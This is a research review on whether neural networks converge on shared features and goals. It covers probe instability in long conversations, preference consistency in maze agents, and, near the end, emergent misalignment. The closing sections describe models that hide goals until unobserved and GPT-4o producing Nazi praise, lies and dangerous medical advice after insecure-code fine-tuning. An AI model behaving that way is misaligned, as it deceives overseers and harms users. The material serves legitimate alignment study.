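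The proof is short. One can compute Alice's variable from $X_1$ or from $X_2$, and the two results always match. But given Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two results are too. Independent results can always match only if just one value is possible, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee, because Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, so Alice's has to follow from each of them. Wentworth and Lorell show that these results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

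This is the most rigorous argument for convergence, but it assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, and natural latents don't always exist. It also applies to only one distribution at a time. Suppose $X_1$ is a view of the coin in CoinRun, $X_2$ is a view of the wall, and the two share only their position during training. That position is a natural latent. If one agent computed it from the coin and another from the wall, the two agents would have the same concept throughout training but different concepts once somebody moved the coin.

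Others doubt that natural concepts are unique. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, while the navigators found Western maps extremely hard to understand. A defender of the hypothesis replied that people's needs do affect which concepts they use, and that a tribe near the equator may never need "snow". The defender claimed only that natural concepts are distinct enough that two people who both have a concept of snow will have the same one, which is much weaker than claiming that every capable system learns the same features.

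### How much of the similarity is real

Two papers from 2026 found problems with how researchers had measured convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks get higher CKA similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Width raises the scores because unrelated activations match by chance when each layer has many units compared with the number of inputs. Depth also raises them because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

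Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each image has the wrong one, and to repeat the whole comparison many times. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

This correction lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17 if shuffled data score 0.4. When Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement or even in the distances between neighbours.

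Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even shared nearest neighbours are strong evidence that two models represent inputs in the same way. In a set of 1,024 image-caption pairs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and two models may share them just because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pairs, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

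When they enlarged the set to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the measure still worked. Agreement was stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They think image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and they describe the result as a set of "overlapping Umwelten". This also explains why Gröger and colleagues still found agreement among neighbours, because the neighbourhoods in that data were broad.

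Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information is not the whole problem. On one measure, however, the details matched about as well as the broad categories. Within a single class of object, vision and language models agreed on how to order the images 77–85% as well as two vision models did. For the classes as wholes, the figure was about 84%.

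The trend towards convergence may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer, stronger models were no closer to vision models than the earlier trend predicted, and usually further away. The trend partly continued on two of the simpler benchmarks.

Language models resemble each other much more than they resemble vision models, but *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their agreement, too, is strong for the overall arrangement and weaker for local structure. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 reasoning problems and split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first tell whether the model's answer would be right. The models took in the problems in similar ways but then processed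 them differently, with an average CKA between 14 models of 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

Two more of Usama and Chang's results should make us doubt that similarity is a sign of truth. Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics. Networks with random weights were also more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). They used CKA without the correction for chance, so the absolute numbers mean little, but the second result shows that networks can score high without learning anything.

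Opinion is divided on whether capable systems learn features that hold in every environment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the problem of the frog and the fly. Similarity between two networks' internal states doesn't settle what those states represent, and the paper suggests looking at how each network uses them in its tasks.

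### The argument from shared constraints

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, by Victoria Bosch, Rowan Sommers and colleagues, offers another explanation of the remaining similarity. On this view, a system's representations are a compromise between its constraints, which include its surroundings, senses, goals and energy supply. A network's constraints are its architecture, training data and objective. Systems with similar constraints develop similar representations. The networks in these studies would therefore be alike because people took the photographs and wrote the texts used in training, named the categories and chose the designs.

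The two hypotheses differ most clearly in what they imply about systems with different representations. If there is one best representation, a system that departs from it has made errors or hasn't finished learning, and these departures should vary from system to system. The differences should instead be systematic and often useful if constraints determine representations.

Bosch and colleagues find many differences of the second kind among animals. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, compared with three in humans. Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass. Brain connectivity is more similar in closely related species, and it can differ even between species that evolved in overlapping environments. People also differ from one another. Some visual illusions work better in some cultures than in others, and experience with reading, cars or Pokémon can produce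 specialised brain regions.

Most vision models trained in the usual way recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape. Bosch and colleagues add that better performance doesn't necessarily make a network more like a brain. The evidence is mixed, since *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models that generalise well are more similar to each other and to human brain activity.

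The animal evidence is sound, but it counts against a stronger claim than the one Huh and colleagues make. They acknowledge that systems with different information can't converge completely, and they limit their argument to systems that must do many tasks well. A mantis shrimp gets different information than humans do and doesn't have to do many tasks well. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't have human representations, because its body and needs would be different, but nobody can test this.

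Their evidence from networks is more relevant, but they count differences between networks that started from different random weights as systematic. A random seed isn't an environment or a need, so it is hard to see what such a difference is an adaptation to. Appealing to "constraints" also risks explaining any result, since any similarity between two systems can be attributed to a shared constraint and any difference to a constraint that differed.

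Researchers can test the hypothesis by deliberately varying the constraints. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) did this by training networks on datasets and tasks that overlapped to different degrees. More overlap of either kind made the networks more alike. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on data and senses far from human ones, such as smell and echolocation. If those networks still came to resemble vision and language models, the result would count against Bosch and colleagues' own explanation.

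Bosch and colleagues allow that some features may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation provide very different information, but all of them can reveal a solid object that blocks the way. They would explain a universal feature as one that every system's constraints happen to favour. The disagreement is therefore about how many such features there are and why they exist.

### What each side predicts in a new setting

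Each hypothesis roughly implies a prediction about systems that move to a new environment, though neither includes an explicit one. If capable networks converge on a model of reality, the best ones should continue to agree with each other on unfamiliar inputs, and their features should keep tracking the same things. If representations depend on constraints, they should keep working where the new environment resembles the old one in whatever shaped them. Where it doesn't, they should fail in ways that depend on each system's data and design.

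*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Their representations of small molecules were substantially alike, even though the models took in different kinds of input. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, better ones had more similar representations. The models agreed on inputs like their training data, though they still grouped by training dataset, and on unfamiliar inputs they grouped by architecture. This roughly matches the second prediction.

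A result from language models offers more support for convergence. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) describes a simple mathematical map that translates one model's final representations into another's. A map fitted only on Wikipedia articles or film reviews still preserved most of the accuracy on unrelated tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. This shows that the match between the models extends beyond a single task. However, the new material was new only to the map, since the models had presumably seen plenty of news in training.

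Even perfect agreement in a new setting wouldn't show that the features were the right ones. If every hospital network learned to recognise metal tokens, their representations could match everywhere and all of them would still fail in Indiana. Convergence makes it more likely that a feature is present in the data, but measures of similarity don't show whether the feature stays linked to what people care about.

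### Whether a feature keeps its meaning during a conversation

These studies all compare different networks. A more basic requirement for a stable feature is that it means the same thing at different times inside one network. Lampinen and colleagues tested this, and much depends on how they set up the experiment.

The researchers used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. A language model wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true. The researchers checked the results by hand. Because "yes" was right as often as "no", a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

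For each question, they put both possible answers in the model's mouth and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model represents an answer even if it would never have given it. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations to get a score $\phi$, on 90% of the generic questions and tested it on the rest. A positive $\phi$ means that the probe classifies the answer as factual. To summarise the results for a set of questions $Q$, they used the margin

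$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it subtracts 3. A negative total means that the probe ranks the answers in the wrong order overall.

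In the first test, a short exchange, the user announced that it was opposite day. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as it should if the model was following the user's premise. The probe's margin became negative, and a similar probe for ethics also flipped. The obvious explanation is that the first probe had found something like "the answer the model is supposed to give", which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the true one.

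So Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new probe on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange. The new probe's direction had to separate true answers from false ones even when the model was giving false ones. They used this probe in their main experiments.

They replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, an AI system discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. These are the model's accuracies on the questions before and after:

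| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues report no figures for the two combinations marked with a dash.

The improved probe followed the same pattern. Its margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions through both conversations but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The chakra result is more informative, because people agree more about whether chakras have power than about whether a language model is conscious.

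The representations flipped in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the discussion of consciousness and let Gemma write its own replies. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request, hardly changed the margin. One about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more. So exposure to strange claims isn't enough to produce the larger effect, and the model's own part in the conversation seems to matter.

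The 12-billion-parameter Gemma also flipped, while the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it uses context less. If more capable models had steadier features, one would expect the larger model to have changed less.

### Steering, probes and autoencoders

If the meaning of a direction can change, tools that depend on it can go wrong. One such tool is steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change what it does. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction, at the point just before the model answers, that made it more likely to say "yes". With no conversation, steering worked as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same push made the model more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness it mostly worked as before, so a successful check in one long conversation is no guarantee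 for the next. (This direction comes from a different point in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction itself affects the answers.)

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction without being told which answers are true. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. Of 100 attempts, they kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly with no conversation. After a long conversation, these often did worse than chance, in many cases even on generic facts, which the labelled probe had still classified correctly.

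Sparse autoencoders have the same problem in principle, because researchers usually name each feature after the inputs that activate it, and the name is useful only if the feature means the same thing throughout a text. Lampinen and colleagues question that assumption but didn't test any autoencoders, so their results give a reason to doubt it but don't show how often it fails. Autoencoders have successfully predicted what a model would learn from preference data, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the test used prompts from the training dataset.

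A developer who wants to use a probe as a lie detector needs it most in conversations where the model has drifted into an unusual role. The probe's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of its accuracy in those conversations, and its training set probably contains few of them.

### Whether the probe measured factuality at all

The probe's classifications flipped either because the model had come to represent different statements as true or because the probe had only ever tracked what the model would say in its current role.

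Several results support the second reading, that the model is playing a role. The flips followed the speaker in the debate, and they were weak after stories, where the model was an author and not a character. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier answers after the user asked it to review them, and the margin moved much of the way back. Such quick reversals are more typical of roles than of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in anything like belief.

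The improved probe is their main evidence against the simplest form of this reading. On opposite day it distinguished true answers from the ones the model was about to give, so it wasn't merely predicting the output. In the last exchange, the probe's margin on generic questions shrank although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, which is further evidence that the probe does not just track the model's answers.

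But in opposite day the speaker knows the truth and says the reverse, while someone who sincerely preaches about chakras believes what they say. A probe for "what this character believes" would pass the opposite-day test and still flip in the chakras conversation. The experiment can't distinguish that probe from one that measured factuality until the model's representation of the facts changed.

A better test would fit a probe on many characters with different false beliefs and then try it on new characters. If the probe found a direction that still separated true from false, the model would have represented the facts all along, and the earlier probe would have missed this. If a thorough search found no such direction, the first reading would look stronger. Either way, the existing probe is unreliable in these conversations, and its users could not have known this from its accuracy on general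 facts.

### Shared features and shared goals

Even if capable systems learn the same stable features, that wouldn't give them the same goals. Two chess players can understand a position the same way while each tries to beat the other.

None of the evidence for convergence is about goals. Huh and colleagues compared how networks represent images and text, not what any system does with them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence remains largely unexplored even in models that predict the effects of actions, and those models don't choose between the effects. Wentworth describes natural abstractions as the inputs to human values. If he is right, an AI system would probably have a concept of a tree or a person that matches ours, which would make it easier to tell the system what we care about, but the system wouldn't necessarily care about the same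 things.

The Umwelt hypothesis doesn't predict which goals a system will acquire in training. Bosch and colleagues list a system's goals among the constraints that shape its representations, so they take the goals as given. Their view does imply that systems with different goals may learn different features.

The limited evidence suggests that a system's goals don't always follow from the features it has learned. The maze-solving mouse had channels that tracked the cheese, but in many mazes it still went to the corner. Usama and Chang found something similar in language models. A probe trained on one model could predict whether another would answer correctly, though only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (66% against 62.9%). When they removed the information the probe had used, at most 5.5% of the answers changed. Among the agents that had learned to find yellow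 lines, changing only the random seed sometimes changed which objects an agent preferred.

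## Whether behaviour in new settings follows a coherent goal

If the features a system has learned don't determine what it will pursue, its training history might. Brown and Young trained agents on known sequences of goals, then had them choose between pairs of objects, most of them new to the agent, to find out whether an agent's choices would be consistent with one another and whether someone could predict them from its training history alone.

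### The experiment

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal object keeps the same colour and shape throughout a stage of training, but its position is random in each new maze. It can be black, red or blue, and its shape can be a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one of the three colour channels in the agent's image, so they expected blue to repeat the red results. The copies added 96 agents, for a total of 108. Brown and Young describe the preferences of these 108 agents in their first analysis. In the second, they try to predict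 preferences, and they add 190 agents that trained with a worthless second object in at least some of their mazes, for a total of 298.

In the test, every maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added the colour green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which had never been part of a goal. The four colours and six shapes made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time without reaching either.

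### Whether the choices are consistent

Nothing in the reward obliges an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to fit together. It might prefer red rings to green crosses, green crosses to blue circles, and blue circles to red rings. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ and assumed that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

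This is a strong assumption, because it means that two preferences determine a third. If an agent picks $A$ over $B$ 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If it also picks $B$ over $C$ 75% of the time, the odds multiply, so it must pick $A$ over $C$ at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that usually picks $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$, and $C$ over $A$.

They split each agent's 276 pairs into four groups of 69. They fitted the scores to three groups with the Elo system used to rate chess players, then used those scores to predict the agent's choices in the fourth, repeating this until each group had been the test. On average across the larger set of agents, the scores identified the object that the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

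That figure leaves out near-ties, pairs where the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, but some of the remaining errors are probably still noise. If an agent is indifferent between two objects and reaches one or the other in all 100 mazes, chance alone will produce a gap of 10 points or more over a third of the time. The agents may therefore be somewhat more consistent than the figure indicates, and their behaviour is clearly not erratic.

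### What training leaves behind

One might still expect an agent to pursue whatever it trained on last. To see what agents valued, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given feature, such as all crosses or all red objects. They did this for the 108 agents that had trained without a second object in the maze.

Some features influenced the agents' choices much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses mattered most and black mattered least, presumably because the walls were also black.

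Early preferences also survived later training. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred diamonds and blue things, though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. To test whether this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents whose history differed only in that feature. The feature scored much higher in the first group, whether or not the two goals shared anything else.

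Existing preferences could stop new ones from forming. One agent had already learned to pursue a red object of another shape when it began to train on a red cross. It came to value red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. The agents' learning curves suggest why. Their reward often fell when the goal changed and then quickly recovered, but some agents' reward did not fall because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Such an agent receives nearly the full reward from the beginning of the second stage, so it has little incentive to learn about the new shape. In animal learning, psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone precedes a shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

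It follows that the order of training should matter when two goals share a feature. Brown and Young found that in those cases agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second in training. They saw no strong effect of order when the two goals shared no features.

### Latent policy gradients

They then tried to predict all these preferences from the training histories with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces an agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with a list of ten numbers $w$, one for each colour and shape. These numbers are latent variables, meaning that they aren't measured directly. The method simulates how each stage of training would change them, then uses the results to predict the agent's preferences.

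Let $\phi$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which features an object has. The object's value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $S$ is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries set how strongly each feature drives learning, and the others let training on one feature affect the value of another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$. With two objects, the chances of reaching each one and of reaching neither are in proportion to $e^{v_1}$, $e^{v_2}$ and 1.

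Training on a goal $g$ changes $w$ step by step so as to increase

$$J = p_g + \tau\, h(p_g), \qquad h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second is largest when $p_g$ is one half, so it holds the agent back from perfect reliability, and $\tau$ sets how strongly. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the direction of each step is

$$\nabla J = (1 - \tau v_g)\, p_g (1 - p_g)\, S^\top \phi_g.$$

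Every step is therefore along the same line, $S^\top \phi_g$, and the steps shrink to nothing once the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. Given enough steps, training ends at

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^\top \phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi_g.$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of its target before this stage of training. The settings of $w$ that give the goal exactly its target value form a plane, and training moves $w$ to the nearest point on that plane. A second stage starts where the first ended and moves $w$ to the nearest point on a different plane.

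### A worked example

Suppose each shape has a saliency of 2, each colour has a saliency of 1, no feature affects another, $w$ starts at zero, and the target value is 3. For a red cross, $S^\top \phi_g$ is 2 for the cross and 1 for red, and its squared length is $4 + 1 = 5$. The shortfall is 3, so the latent for the cross rises by $3/5 \times 2 = 1.2$ and the latent for red by $3/5 \times 1 = 0.6$. The red cross now has a value of $2 \times 1.2 + 0.6 = 3$, which matches the target. The value is 2.4 for a blue cross and 0 for a blue ring.

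Next, the agent trains on a red ring. This is already worth 0.6 because it is red, so the shortfall is only 2.4. The latent for the ring rises by $2.4/5 \times 2 = 0.96$, and the one for red rises by 0.48 to 1.08. The latent for the cross stays at 1.2, because the red ring isn't a cross. These are the values of several objects after different histories:

| Object | Red cross only | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring only |
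|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 3 | 3.48 | 0.6 |
| Red ring | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Blue cross | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 1.92 | 2.4 |
| Blue diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blue cross keeps its value of 2.4 through a training stage that contained no crosses, so the early preference persists. Blocking holds the blue ring to 1.92, whereas training on the red ring alone would have given it 2.4. Surprisingly, the middle column also shows that after the second stage the agent values the red cross more than the red ring it was just trained on. If it reached one of the two, that object would be the cross about 62% of the time. Training didn't correct this because the two objects never appeared in the same maze.

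If the first goal had been a blue cross, it would have shared no features with the second. The second stage would then have left everything from the first stage unchanged, and the order would have made no difference.

The saliencies that Brown and Young fitted to their agents don't separate shapes from colours as neatly as the example does. On a scale where the example has 4 for shapes and 1 for colours, crosses came out at 8.9, rings and pluses at 6.1, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, diamonds at 3.5 and black at 1.6. Diamonds are weaker than red, which fits the agent that trained on a red diamond and went for red things. In the fitted model, training on rings also makes crosses less attractive, and training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, perhaps because diamonds and circles look alike in such small pictures.

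### How well the history predicts the choices

Brown and Young scored predictions with a loss that is 0 when the predicted and observed rates agree exactly. Treating all three outcomes (either object, or neither) as equally likely gives a loss of 0.3679. Latent policy gradients reduced this to 0.1513, using 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents. The lowest loss possible for any method that values an object by adding up its features was 0.1247, which they found by ignoring the training histories and fitting 2,980 feature values to the agents' own choices. Predicting from the histories therefore achieved about 89% of the possible improvement. The result hardly changed when they predicted the behaviour of agents whose training histories they had left out of the fitting.

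A version of the method that was given only the last stage of training achieved 67% of the possible improvement, so the earlier stage matters. A version that treated both goals as if the agent had trained on them at once scored 0.1534, or 88%. Adding the order of the stages improved this very little, which is not very surprising, because many of the agents had only one stage of training, and in the simplest form of the model order matters only when two goals share a feature. Order mattered more in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two. The loss in that test was 0.1851 with the order and 0.2018 without it. They accept that their model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

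The method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that weren't near-ties. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which an agent reached neither object, accuracy fell to 79.0%, probably because excluding them brings in more pairs of objects that the agent seldom went for. So the method is better at predicting what an agent will go for than at ranking objects it mostly ignores.

These results come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one family of toy mazes, with at most two stages of training. Each training history produced only one agent, from one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories partly make up for this. That seems fair for averages over dozens of agents, such as the stronger influence of shape. It doesn't help with individual cases like the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds, because a different seed might have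 produced an agent that behaved differently.

### Shape in one maze, colour in another

The preference for shape appears to contradict Langosco and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which an agent trained on yellow lines usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both experiments used mazes, convolutional networks and the same learning algorithm. In both, colour and shape predicted the reward equally well during training.

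The agents differed in how well they could see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the largest of the original mazes, the line and the gem took up one to four coloured pixels in the agent's image, when they were visible at all, which is too few to show much of a shape. Brown and Young drew every object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Colour must have been far easier to extract than shape in the original maze, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks lean towards features that are easier to extract.

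Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's smaller maze, where the shapes were clear. The colour channels help to explain this. The yellow line was bright in the red and green channels, and a yellow gem keeps both, while a red line keeps only the red. The researchers also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is bright in all three channels, and replaced the textured backgrounds with plain black ones. When these agents were offered a white gem or a yellow line, which is still bright in two channels, only one strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly capable, so firm preferences for colour over shape were very rare. The choice of colours may not be the whole reason, because removing the textures also changed the choices of agents trained on yellow lines.

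Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results don't fit an explanation based on colour channels. An agent trained on a red line against a black background can only have found it through the red channel, where a yellow line looks exactly the same. By that explanation, these agents should have easily chosen a yellow line over a red gem. Instead, they divided about evenly between the two, and the researchers say they don't know why.

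Work on image classifiers gives no general rule either. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on photographs matched objects by shape more than by colour, much as people do. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that, on simple computer-drawn figures, every type of network tested relied far more on colour than on shape.

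In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to making networks choose between conflicting cues, because a network may pick the cue that stands out more in an artificial test even if it depends on another in ordinary use. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the fine texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the small-scale shapes. These results contradict the widely repeated finding that such networks rely mainly on texture. The same type of network with more modern training kept 62% on the shuffled images. They also found that shape mattered most for everyday photographs, colour for medical images and texture for images taken from above the earth.

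Which features carried over in these mazes depended on the size of the objects, the particular colours and shapes, the background and probably the network, so "agents prefer shape" and "agents prefer colour" are both too general. Ritter and colleagues found that the strength of the shape preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, although the networks classified images about equally well. A developer would have to test each new agent to learn which features it would carry into deployment.

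### What consistent choices show

Consistent behaviour is not evidence of a goal if goals can refer to the system's own actions, because some such goal will fit anything the system does. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a robot that only twitches, which perfectly pursues the goal of twitching as it does.

Brown and Young's test is much harder to pass than that. It assigns scores to objects, not to the agent's own actions, and 24 scores had to predict choices that were not used to fit them. The agents could easily have failed, but they mostly passed, which shows that they had stable preferences over objects, including ones they had never seen.

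Those preferences would be expected if each agent carried a learned goal into the new mazes. But the agent in the worked example would pass the same test perfectly, and it has only a short list of weights on cues. It adds up the weights of the features it detects and tends towards the option with the larger total. Latent policy gradients predict real agents fairly well by treating them this way. So the 89.7% is evidence against the view that agents behave incoherently outside training, but it doesn't favour either the goal view or the cue view.

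Behaviour that the feature weights fail to explain might reflect a goal. When Brown and Young gave every object its own score for each agent, instead of adding up the weights of its features, the lowest possible loss fell from 0.1247 to 0.0921. Perhaps some agents valued a red cross beyond the value they gave to redness and to crosses separately. But this fit used 7,152 parameters instead of 2,980, and extra parameters always improve a fit. Even if some agents did respond to the combination of features, it could be a cue rather than a goal.

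A stable ranking of an agent's choices may not reflect its goals. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. In a maze with no locks, where it could have walked straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. It is more plausible that the agent was following a routine than that it valued the blue key most and the gem, the object of the task, hardly at all. When the researchers added the same constant to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time. They suggest that this change imitates the network's state later in the sequence, when the blue key is already gone.

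Averages can also hide how an agent chooses. Each of Brown and Young's preferences is a rate over 100 mazes with the objects in different places. An agent that picks the cross 70% of the time might lean slightly towards crosses in every maze, or it might take whichever object is closer, with some allowance for crosses. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied was more like the second. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they had allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that weighed the effort of reaching its goal would respond to the number of steps, so being drawn to whatever looks near is more like responding to a cue.

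Looking inside the network may help, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that it is necessary, because an agent with a mistaken picture of the maze can fail to reach its goal while pursuing it sensibly. Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They argue that tests of behaviour and tests of internal states both depend on how the researcher defines the possible goals, so neither can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and the formal measures don't specify which of these goals to distinguish. The maze experiments partly support their argument. Brown and Young scored objects by colour and shape because those were the features they had designed, whereas some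 of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied responded to brightness in a single channel.

Researchers can still ask the narrower question of whether an agent finds another way to get what it seems to want when the usual way is blocked. The goal view and the cue view differ on this, but Brown and Young couldn't test it because they discarded every maze in which a wall cut off any of the open squares, so their agents always had a clear path to both objects. Putting an agent's favourite object behind a door that opens with an unfamiliar switch would be more informative than testing another 276 pairs.

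## Whether a language model keeps one set of goals or switches with context

An agent trained to reach one or two objects in a maze has few possible goals. A language model learns from text by huge numbers of people with incompatible goals, and it can imitate many of them. Developers then train it to act as one character, a helpful assistant. When the model behaves well in one conversation and badly in another, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have a single goal that it hides until it has an opportunity to pursue it. It may have learned several characters and play whichever one suits the context. Or the prompt may contain cues that trigger certain responses, with no goal or character behind them.

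These explanations lead to different predictions. A model with a hidden goal should misbehave when it has something to gain or is unlikely to be caught. A model that switches characters should change in many ways at once. A model that only responds to cues should misbehave when the prompt resembles the examples it learned the bad behaviour from, and its behaviour should resemble those examples too.

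### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on programming tasks in which the assistant always supplied code with security flaws and never mentioned the flaws. According to Dubiński and colleagues, four of whom worked on that study, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples produces many kinds of bad behaviour. *Nature* published an account of the work in 2026.

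In the original study, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked programming, so the model's behavior depended on context. When the users in the training data asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, the same code did not produce broad misalignment in the tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that this is because those examples don't imply that the assistant is malicious. If so, the model learns from its training examples both how to write insecure code and what kind of assistant would write it.

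### Mixing in good data, or adding it afterwards

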